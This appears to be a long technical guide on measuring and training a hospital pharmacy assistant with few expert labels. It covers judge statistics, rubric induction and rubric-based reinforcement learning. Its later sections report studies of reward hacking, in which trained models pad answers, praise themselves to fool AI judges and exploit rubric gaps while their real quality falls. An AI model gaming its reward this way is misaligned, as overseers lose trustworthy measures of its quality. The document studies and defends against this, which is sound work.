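The margins above rely on a normal approximation, which can fail badly with few labels. If the pharmacists passed all 20 answers, the approximation would give a pass rate of 100% with a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which allows for the small sample, runs from 84% to 100%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many such methods in simulations and released the better ones as evalstats, a free Python package. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. For fewer than 100 cases, he strongly advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed data. In an example with eight prompts and 20 test items, bootstrap intervals contained the true difference between two prompts only 88% or 82% of the time, depending on the version, instead of the intended 95%. The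 safer intervals were so wide with 20 items that they almost never ruled out even the worst prompt, but with 80 items they did so in 97% of trials.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels per system for a correction based on a judge, and evalstats won't report a result with fewer than 15. He also suggests two thresholds for the judge's r². At 0.4 or above, the judge makes the labels as useful as roughly one and a half times as many. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The hospital's judge has an r² of 0.14, so by this rule the group should either rely on the pharmacists' labels alone or improve the judge and test it on new labels.

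In August 2026, Gao and colleagues measured the saving in human labels. When there are far more unlabelled cases than labelled ones, the share of labels saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' score differences for two systems. A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40% of the labels. They tested the method on six machine-translation datasets, with 20 to 200 labelled inputs and 800 unlabelled ones. The 95% intervals based only on one AI judge's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals did so close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

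But their standard significance test could be unreliable with few labels, partly because it estimates the judge's weight from the same small sample. They recommend a permutation test instead, which randomly reverses the differences between two systems many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. This test detected fewer real differences than the standard test but produced fewer false positives.

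The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with experts. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, raw judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge's slight preference for, say, longer answers looks like a real difference in quality. In one constructed example, a plainer writing style truly improved quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favored longer answers and its scores showed no difference. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each style gave an estimated gain of 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.3.

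Some corrections can make the result worse. The Rogan–Gladen method, which comes from medical testing, estimates how often the judge passes good answers and how often it fails bad ones, then uses these two rates to correct its overall pass rate. For the hospital's judge, the rates are 87.5% and 50%. The method divides by their sum minus one, which is 0.375, so a one-point change in the judge's pass rate on the log changes the corrected pass rate by 2.7 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen method in large samples.

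The hospital needs new labels for each new version of the assistant, even if the judge stays the same. The engineer can't safely measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them, because those rates can differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that on biology questions, one judge was much better at distinguishing one model's right answers from its wrong ones (a score of 0.38 on the same measure) than it was with another model's answers (0.09). Using shared error rates to compare models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model performed well in his simulations.

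Comparing two versions on the same questions also makes the corrected estimate more precise. In Gao and colleagues' data, giving the two systems different inputs increased the estimate's variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Labelling two answers to each of thirty questions would take ten hours at ten minutes per answer.

A different approach accepts a little bias to get a steadier estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the expert labels to set plausible limits for the judge's error rates, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those limits. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. But if the limits are wrong, the estimate will be biased, and the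 hospital would struggle to detect that with only 100 labels.

### Rare, severe errors

Suppose the pharmacists read 100 random answers and find none that could seriously harm a patient. If the true rate of such answers were 3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore can't rule out a rate of about 3%, which would mean nearly 60 dangerous answers in the log. As a rule of thumb, if n random cases contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the pharmacists would have to read about 3,000 answers without finding a failure, which is more than the whole log.

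The judge can't do much to narrow this gap. Suppose 1% of answers are dangerous, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 5.85% of the log, and about 85% of the flags would be false alarms. If 2% were dangerous, it would flag 6.7%. To tell 1% from 2%, the hospital would need to know the judge's false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a point, but with 100 labels it can estimate that rate only to within about four points.

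*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a test loses when the judge's error rates are unknown. Its test checks whether a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit, and raises the standard of proof to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In the paper's main illustration, with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method did worse than an ideal test given the judge's true error rates. For dangerous medication advice, a hospital would want a far lower limit, and at that level even a small error in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate can be larger than the failure rate being measured.

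Prediction-powered inference has a related problem. If the sample contains no dangerous answers, the experts' labels are all the same, so their correlation with the judge is undefined. The estimated weight would be zero, and the usual formula would give a failure rate of zero with no margin of error.

The hospital should therefore search for severe errors separately from measuring the average. Suppose 400 answers in the log state a tacrolimus dose. If the pharmacists read 100 of these at random and find no dangerous doses, there are probably no more than ten among all 400. If they instead read 100 at random from the whole log of 2,000 and find no dangerous answers, there could still be nearly 60. The narrower search doesn't cover the other 1,600 answers, which could be dangerous in other ways, such as by leaving out a warning.

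With 108 readings, the hospital can't do both properly. Cutting the random sample to 70 would widen the margin for the overall pass rate from ±7.8 to ±9.4 points and leave 38 readings for the dose answers. Even if all 38 were safe, there could still be 28 dangerous doses among the 400. The 38 readings would be better used on doses that the protocol-checking program has flagged, starting with the largest overdoses. The engineer should keep these labels out of the overall pass rate, because the program selected those answers because they looked wrong.

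## Deriving a reward from a few expert preferences

So far, the hospital group has used the pharmacists' labels to measure the assistant. To improve it by reinforcement learning, the group also needs a reward. It could have the pharmacists compare pairs of answers and train a reward model on their choices, but at 13 minutes each, 70 comparisons would take about 15 of their 18 remaining hours. The random sample of the log would then have to wait or get its own budget. Developers usually train reward models on many thousands of comparisons, so the group will have to get most of what a reward model needs from somewhere else.

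### Why a reward model can't learn from so few

A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that turns an answer into a score. In a model with eight billion parameters, that layer typically receives about 4,000 numbers describing the answer and learns a weight for each. With 40 comparisons and 4,000 weights, some set of weights will almost always reproduce every choice, even if the pharmacists chose at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has learned what they care about.

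Training tends to pick up whatever is easiest to detect. Every answer has a length and a style, whereas a wrong tacrolimus dose may be a single wrong digit that can only be caught by checking the patient's record. A poor explanation can also fit the experts' choices well by chance. Suppose the pharmacists' real standard predicts 85% of their choices, length predicts 75%, and their errors are independent. On 40 comparisons, length will do at least as well as the real standard about 16% of the time. On 1,000 comparisons, this would practically never happen.

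Style can mislead even reward models with far more training data. RM-Bench, a test of such models, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer is more polished. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists five conventional reward models that picked the better answer in 45% to 54% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model with the highest overall score got 92% of the easy pairs right and 45% of the hard ones. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs selected partly because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Three conventional reward models scored between 47% and 50% on it. Both tests were designed to mislead models, so these scores understate how well the models do on ordinary pairs.

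### Six comparisons and two explanations

Suppose a pharmacist compares two answers to each of six questions about a new drug for a patient on tacrolimus. The table shows which answer in each pair has each feature. (The seventh pair comes later.)

| Pair | New drug | Sets a date for the next tacrolimus level | Tells the ward to call the transplant team | Is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voriconazole | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
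| 2 | Clarithromycin | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| 3 | Diltiazem | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| 4 | Rifampicin | Chosen | Chosen | Rejected |
| 5 | Phenytoin | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| 6 | Ritonavir | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| 7 | Fluconazole | Chosen | Rejected | Rejected |

After six pairs, "sets a date" and "tells the ward to call" explain her choices equally well, and answer length explains five of the six. A pharmacist could reasonably want either the date or the call, but the two criteria would produce very different rewards. If the hospital rewards the advice to call, the assistant may learn to end every answer by sending the ward to the transplant team, which would return the work to the three pharmacists whose time the assistant was meant to save.

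More pairs of the same kind won't help, because cautious answers tend to include both features. The engineer needs a pair that the two criteria rank differently, so he makes one from a good answer about fluconazole. He deletes the advice to call from one copy and the date from the other, and adjusts the wording so that the dated copy is shorter. The pharmacist chooses the copy with the date.

If 85% of her choices follow her real standard and the two criteria started out equally plausible, this one choice gives the date criterion an 85% chance of being the right one. A second made-up pair with the same result would raise this to 97%. Both figures assume that one of the two criteria is correct, but she may have had another reason. With a long list of candidates, an irrelevant criterion is likely to match her choices by chance. One that favours either answer at random has a 1 in 64 chance of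 matching all six choices, so among 100 such criteria there is a 79% chance that at least one does. With twelve pairs, the chance falls to about 2%.

### Turning comparisons into criteria

In rubric induction, a language model writes criteria that explain the experts' choices. It can draw on what it learned in training, such as that tacrolimus levels matter and length usually doesn't. An AI judge then applies the criteria, and its verdicts serve as the reward. A pharmacist can read the criteria and remove one, such as "tells the ward to call", but she couldn't edit 4,000 weights this way.

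The best-known method is Auto-Rubric, from October 2025, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. It works as follows:

1. A language model sees a question, two answers and the choice people made, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. A judge applies the criteria to the same two answers. If it picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.
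3. After every ten pairs, a program merges the new criteria with the existing ones and keeps a compact set that overlaps as little as possible.
4. The process stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new.
5. The model arranges the remaining criteria under five headings, with specific checks under each.

For the third step, the program turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how much ground the whole set covers:

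C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

Here E contains the vectors, m is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If every vector has length 1, a single criterion gives C = ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to ½ ln 9, or 1.10. The program keeps adding whichever criterion raises C the most.

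Checking each set of criteria against the known choice filters out sets that don't reproduce it. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the criteria reproduced 86% of the choices at first and 96% after revision. But the model knew the choice when it wrote the criteria, so these figures measure how well the criteria fit choices the model had already seen. In the transplant example, both rival criteria would pass the check. The merging step can't show which is right either, because it selects for variety. If a pharmacist clicks the wrong answer by accident, the criterion that explains her choice will probably be unlike all the others, which makes it more likely to be kept.

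### What 70 general comparisons achieved

On HelpSteer3, Auto-Rubric stopped after 70 pairs (1.5% of the data) with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues then gave the criteria to several judges and tested the judges on four benchmarks of human or factual preference. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and for two trained reward models.

| | RewardBench | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
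|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 92.9 | 74.4 | 86.9 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| With induced criteria | 93.5 | 80.9 | 88.3 | 75.7 | 84.6 |
| Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 82.0 |
| Best Skywork reward model | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 90.9 |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-8B, using criteria derived from 70 preference pairs, beat the Skywork reward model in the third row, which was trained on 26 million. But Qwen3-8B without any criteria was already within 0.2 points of Skywork on average. The 70 pairs added 2.8 points, so most of the performance came from what Qwen3-8B had learned before it was shown any preferences. The best of the trained reward models still scored much higher than Qwen3-8B with the criteria.

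The gain seems real, since five runs with different samples of pairs gave nearly the same scores, but it isn't universal. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the HelpSteer3 criteria lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 87.7% to 83.2%. An older induction method also came within 0.2 points of Auto-Rubric's average with Qwen3-8B.

Some evidence suggests that induced criteria make a reward less biased toward style. Xie and colleagues used their judge to pick the better answer in each pair, then trained a model on those choices. On the Arena-Hard test, its win rate was 54.2%, slightly below the 55.1% of a model trained with Skywork. After an adjustment for style, its win rate rose to 57.0%, while the Skywork-trained model's fell to 50.3%.

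Roy and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found little difference between ways of producing criteria. For each of four collections of comparisons, they gave every method that learns from preferences 1,000 comparisons, then tested on 3,000 others. Judges with Auto-Rubric's criteria matched people's choices 68.7% of the time. Judges with four criteria from AgentEval, which uses a description of the task and no comparisons, did so 68.2% of the time. On one collection, the average Auto-Rubric criterion applied to only 3% of the questions.

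Such small differences make sense if the preferences are general. Language models' training data already includes a great deal of advice on clear and accurate writing, and Auto-Rubric's five headings from HelpSteer3 include "Factual Accuracy & Context Consistency" and "Clarity & Structured Presentation". A transplant pharmacist could add more, because no model's training data includes her hospital's protocol, but she may also need to make many more comparisons. Suppose a rule about one rare drug matters in one pair out of fifty. There is a 67% chance that it won't come up in two consecutive batches of ten, so the process could easily stop before it does. With seventy pairs, the chance of missing it is still 24%.

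These results therefore don't test whether Auto-Rubric would work in a narrow specialty. Xie and colleagues warn that criteria from general chat may not capture the nuances of highly specialised fields, and they suggest inducing new ones there. Even a medical dataset may not provide the missing evidence. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) induced criteria from medical questions among others, but general reward models had ranked the medical answers. Criteria that reproduce those rankings reflect what the reward models score highly, which no doctor had checked.

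### When criteria make a judge worse

A developer might skip the expert comparisons and let the model write its own criteria for each question. Kawabata and Sugawara tested this in *C2* (April 2026). They trained two small reward models on 5,000 general comparisons each, then gave each one rubrics written by the model it was built on. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the model based on Tulu3-8B, but rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the one based on Qwen3-8B.

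They also looked at 300 hard pairs for which the base model had written at least one rubric that GPT-5 rated good and at least one that it rated poor.

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A poor rubric was worse than no rubric. The gap between good and poor rubrics is partly built in, because GPT-5's grades depended in part on how well each rubric separated the preferred answer from the other. Kawabata and Sugawara trained a judge to recognise and ignore misleading rubrics, which raised the averages to 58.3% and 78.5%. The hospital doesn't have the thousands of comparisons needed for that, but it can run its judge with and without the criteria and drop them if they don't help.

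Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap between human criteria and a model's own. Their annotators wrote criteria from the question alone. Each of the seven judges was 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human criteria than with its own. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% accuracy with just two randomly chosen human criteria per question, compared with 58% with its own full list. Generating more lists didn't close the gap. Auto-Rubric recovered 40% of the human criteria, and three-quarters of the criteria it produced matched no human criterion.

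In one of their examples, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria reward an answer that asks for the rate, while the model's criteria reward a correct calculation with an invented rate. The same mistake is possible when a ward asks for a dose without giving the patient's kidney function. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs that judges tend to get wrong, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

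These results are a reason not to trust a criterion just because it sounds sensible. They aren't direct evidence against inferring criteria from the pharmacists' choices, because the models in *C2* wrote their rubrics without knowing which answer was preferred. Good criteria can help. In *CDRRM*, a small judge with no extra training of its own got 81% of RM-Bench's hard pairs right using rubrics from a writer trained on 3,000 examples. The method has a model quote the passage behind each judgement before writing any criteria, and the hospital could copy this precaution without taking up any expert time.

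### Other ways to supply what the comparisons lack

The hospital could start from a general reward model and learn only a few adjustments:

score = g × general score + d × (sets a date) + l × length

Forty comparisons can give usable estimates of three weights, under the same Bradley–Terry model as before. The engineer can then leave out the length term so that the reward doesn't favour longer answers. This works only if some pairs separate length from the date, for the same reason that the hospital needed its seventh pair. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, support starting with general preferences. They found that reward models first trained on millions of rankings from public sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy. But starting from a general reward model also carries over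 its preference for polished answers.

Corrections make more efficient use of expert judgement. If a pharmacist changes only the date of a blood test, the two answers have the same tone, the same dose and almost the same length, so there are few other explanations for why the corrected version is better. But experts probably add text more often than they remove it, so the engineer should check that the corrected versions aren't nearly always longer.

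A handful of worked examples can produce many comparisons if a program treats each example as better than anything the model writes. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) did this in *Show, Don't Tell* with fewer than ten examples per task. Their method's win rate averaged 19 points higher than those of alternatives such as putting the examples in the prompt. The tasks involved writing such as emails and blog posts, and imitating a person's style is probably easier than learning when a dose is safe.

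The hospital could also store the pharmacists' judgements and put some of them in the judge's prompt. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses expert assessments in this way to keep its judge close to professional standards. Such examples can raise or lower accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch marked chemistry answers, five labelled examples raised accuracy by almost three points, but in Xie and colleagues' tests, five example comparisons lowered the average accuracy of five judges out of six. This may be because the chemistry examples concerned the same criteria as the answers being marked, while the comparisons came from a general collection. For a question about rifampicin, the prompt should therefore include stored judgements about rifampicin or similar drugs.

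### The check before training

Whatever method it uses, the hospital should test the reward on new comparisons from an expert who did not help build it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that criteria derived from chosen and rejected answers can inherit quirks of those examples. New comparisons from the same pharmacist would expose some of these quirks, but they would still reflect her personal habits.

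Two of the pharmacists could supply 30 comparisons for the induction, and the third could judge 40 new pairs about other patients without seeing the criteria. The 70 comparisons would take 15 hours. A transplant pharmacist from another hospital would be a better judge for the 40 pairs, if one is available, because colleagues often share habits too.

Suppose the judge with the induced criteria picks the third pharmacist's choice in 32 of the 40 pairs. The 95% interval for its true accuracy is wide, roughly 65% to 90%, and the result is hard to interpret without a baseline. The engineer should run the same judge without the criteria, and also count how often the pharmacist chose the longer answer. If the judge without the criteria gets 26 right, the criteria seem to have added 15 percentage points. But if the two versions disagreed on ten pairs and the one with the criteria was right on eight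 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time.

In some of the 40 pairs, the shorter answer should have the better content, and the engineer should report the results for those pairs separately. He can also score a few answers with both the induced criteria and the rubric the pharmacists wrote earlier, to see whether the two rank the answers alike. *Rubricon* (2026) makes this comparison between generated and expert rubrics in finance, law and health. If the criteria fail and he rewrites them after looking at the third pharmacist's choices, her 40 pairs become development data, and he needs new pairs for the next check.

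## Training against expert criteria and detecting reward hacking

If the reward passes its check, the hospital group can train the assistant on it. Training requires a model whose weights the group or its supplier can change, and a large supply of questions.

### One training step

Much of the research on rubric rewards uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same question. One step works like this:

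1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. An AI judge checks each answer against the rubric, and the weighted verdicts give its reward.
3. A program calculates each answer's advantage, which shows how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The usual formula is:

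advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the assistant writes four answers to the tacrolimus question. The earlier rubric has 30 positive points, so an answer with 24 points gets a reward of 0.80.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if a wrong dose scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misses only the review when the antifungal stops | 0.80 | +1.17 | +1.53 |
| 2. Misses only the dose change | 0.67 | +0.65 | −1.09 |
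| 3. Gives only the right dose and the reason for it | 0.40 | −0.39 | +0.22 |
| 4. Gives only the right dose and invents a fact | 0.13 | −1.43 | −0.65 |

The average reward is 0.50. Answer 2 could poison the patient, but training makes it more likely because the points it earns on other criteria put it above the average. Answer 3 becomes less likely even though it has the right dose. The gate described earlier, which fails any answer with the wrong dose, reverses both results.

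Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the full objective, which training maximises on average:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here A is the advantage, and r is the updated model's probability of writing the answer divided by the old model's. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain, so one lucky answer can't change the model much. KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving.

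If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The engineer should therefore choose questions that the assistant sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in medicine and science. They collected about 20,000 questions in each field and had language models write a rubric for each question from its reference answer. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

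The baselines were a direct rating from one to ten, a similar rating against the reference answer, and a fixed list of general criteria. In the best rubric method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This method scored up to 31% higher than direct rating on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The advantage over rating against a reference was smaller.

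GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. The science gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because the test has known answers.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of rubrics, training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
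| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics from a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics from a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The paper reports no margins of error, so the last two rows are best read as a tie. It says that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. In a similar test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%, so using a stronger model to write the rubrics may make up for much of the guidance lost without references.

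Removing the criteria about mistakes did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to write useful criteria of this kind because anticipating the worst failures takes human experience. If so, describing the mistakes in bad answers is a good use of the pharmacists' time.

### When experts dispute the reference answer

A rubric derived from one reference answer turns that answer's choices into requirements. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrection, and the rubric makes that figure essential. With the paper's weights, an answer that recommends another amount loses 1.0 of 5.3 points, or 19%, even if some physicians would defend that amount.

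During training, answers with other amounts would tend to score below the group's average, so the model would learn to recommend 150, probably without mentioning any doubt.

*Rubrics as Rewards* doesn't test disputed references separately. Physicians often disagree on HealthBench cases, so a model could improve on average while getting worse on contested questions. The finding should hold for doses set by the hospital's protocol, but there is little reason to extend it to questions the pharmacists disagree on.

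A second pharmacist could check the references before a model turns them into rubrics, and mark any choice she disagrees with. Checking 20 references at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours.

### A legal case

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese legal experts to define what makes a good response, not to grade individual answers. The experts listed the requirements, then refined the list by comparing models' answers with reference answers. The final list covers style, elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision), and the chain of reasoning.

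Simple programs score style by how much it differs from that of real judgments, for example in sentence length and the frequency of conjunctions. An AI judge scores the elements. A program scores the reasoning if the task prescribes the steps, and otherwise an AI judge does. Cai and colleagues ranked answers from five models by these scores, trained a reward model for each part on its rankings, and then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO.

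| Quality tested | After imitating examples | After GRPO with a simpler automatic reward | After GRPO with the expert-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Elements (out of 100) | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 |
| Reasoning (out of 100) | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 |

The simpler reward checked the final outcome for elements and reasoning, and measured word overlap with a reference text for style. The gain on elements is the most convincing because that test compares charges, statutes and sentences with known answers. Reasoning barely improved, though it is probably where lawyers' judgement matters most. The main results include no blind comparison by lawyers, so they don't show whether a lawyer would prefer the trained model's work.

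### How few expert-graded tasks are enough?

The best evidence for training against expert criteria comes from work with hundreds of tasks or more, outside regulated fields. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a model with four billion parameters on about 900 expert-written tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling. Each task had 10 to 40 criteria. On held-out tasks, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by a model about 60 times larger without this training. The trained model's scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests.

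The gains are large, but they come from a single training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of data. The criteria also took a lot of expert time. Writing 19 criteria for each of 900 tasks would take 570 hours if each criterion took two minutes, which is a guess.

Rao and Callison-Burch used fewer tasks and got a smaller gain. They had 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria, and used 80% for training and 20% for validation. The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. They also chose the best version of the model using these 81 prompts, so the true gain is probably smaller. The training score began to fall after the third pass through the data.

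Neither result shows that a few dozen tasks would be enough. With only 30 questions, the model would see each one repeatedly and could learn habits that suit only those questions. The hospital can avoid this by applying its shared criteria to hundreds of questions from the log. The pharmacists' time would then limit how many criteria it has, but not how many questions it can use.

Existing records can also supply training tasks. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) built 18,581 training questions from published case reports. Each question asks what the next step would be, and the report's continuation serves as the answer. Training raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 55.2% to 66.7%. No clinician adjudicated the questions, which they call the main limitation. The continuation also shows what doctors did next, which may not have been the best choice.

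### How models exploit a fixed rubric

There are often easier ways to raise a reward than giving better advice. An assistant can mention every likely criterion, add warnings to every answer, or use phrases that the judge accepts but a pharmacist wouldn't. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models began to praise themselves, for example by calling their advice the most relevant, and this often fooled the judge.

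Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. To study the judge's mistakes, they trained one medical model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three of a group of leading models. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

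The judges made three common kinds of mistake, shown here with examples from the hospital's field.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a date and a target level, and the answer gives only the date |
| Assuming something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The answer mentions an interaction, and the judge assumes it says that levels will rise |
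| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The answer discusses monitoring, and the judge accepts it as setting a date |

A stronger judge can't fix a gap in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading AI judges compare a model's answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

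A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, while less than 9% went to checking accuracy or avoiding faults. The hospital's rubric could have the same problem, because 30 of its 36 points (83%) reward content. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, so the result is evidence that two automatic standards conflict, not proof that physicians would prefer the original answers.

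### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether adding up separate criteria contributes to the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps, three times with different random seeds. They measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria) and appropriateness (the score on other physician-written criteria kept out of training). The appropriateness criteria include, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria.

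| Model or training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the paper's remedy | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case. Shorter answers did little to restore appropriateness, so length wasn't the main cause of its decline.

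The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The hospital can run this test in an afternoon, before any training and without a pharmacist.

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of care. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Extra advice can't make up for a missed decision in the same group, although it can still earn points in another.

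The hospital would have to choose its groups carefully. If it put the dose, the blood-test date and the later review in one all-or-nothing group worth 24 points, answer 2 in the first table would fall from 20 points to 6. But answer 1, which omitted only the later review, would also fall to 6, so training would reward both answers equally. Partial credit within groups did about as well as ProRubric in the study, with an appropriateness of 36.3, so the hospital doesn't need to make every group all-or-nothing.

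ProRubric recovered only part of the loss, and its answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's. A model trained to imitate ready-made answers released with the training questions did better. It reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and a HealthBench score about equal to ProRubric's, though its medical exam score fell by 5.7 points. Imitating expert answers had come last in *Rubrics as Rewards*, perhaps because physicians' brief answers score poorly on long checklists. The hospital should therefore try imitation on the pharmacists' corrected drafts first, and use the result as the baseline for reinforcement learning.

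### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric can't list faults that appear only once training has begun. Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria as training proceeds:

1. For each question, the current model and an earlier version each write eight answers.
2. A language model compares them in pairs and turns the differences into new weighted criteria.
3. It removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
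4. The judge scores the current answers with the original and new criteria together.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on separate sets of general questions and expert-written science and maths problems, all with human-written rubrics. The baseline used only those rubrics.

| Test | Fixed human-written rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general instructions), win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
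| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Expert problems, rubric score | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2% | 38.1% |

The first row shows the paper's headline gain of up to eight points. Adjusting for length reduces it to 2.4 points, and the gain on the expert problems is similar. AI judges produced all these figures except the GPQA-Diamond accuracy.

The new criteria also come from a model that has no information about what the experts want. If newer answers cite more guidelines, it could produce a criterion that rewards citing them, whether or not they apply. The hospital could use the method to propose criteria and have a pharmacist approve them. At two minutes each, reviewing 30 would take her an hour.

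Other defences need no new expert input. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead describes repairing faulty criteria before training starts. Neither method removes the need to check the model during training.

### Monitoring and when to stop

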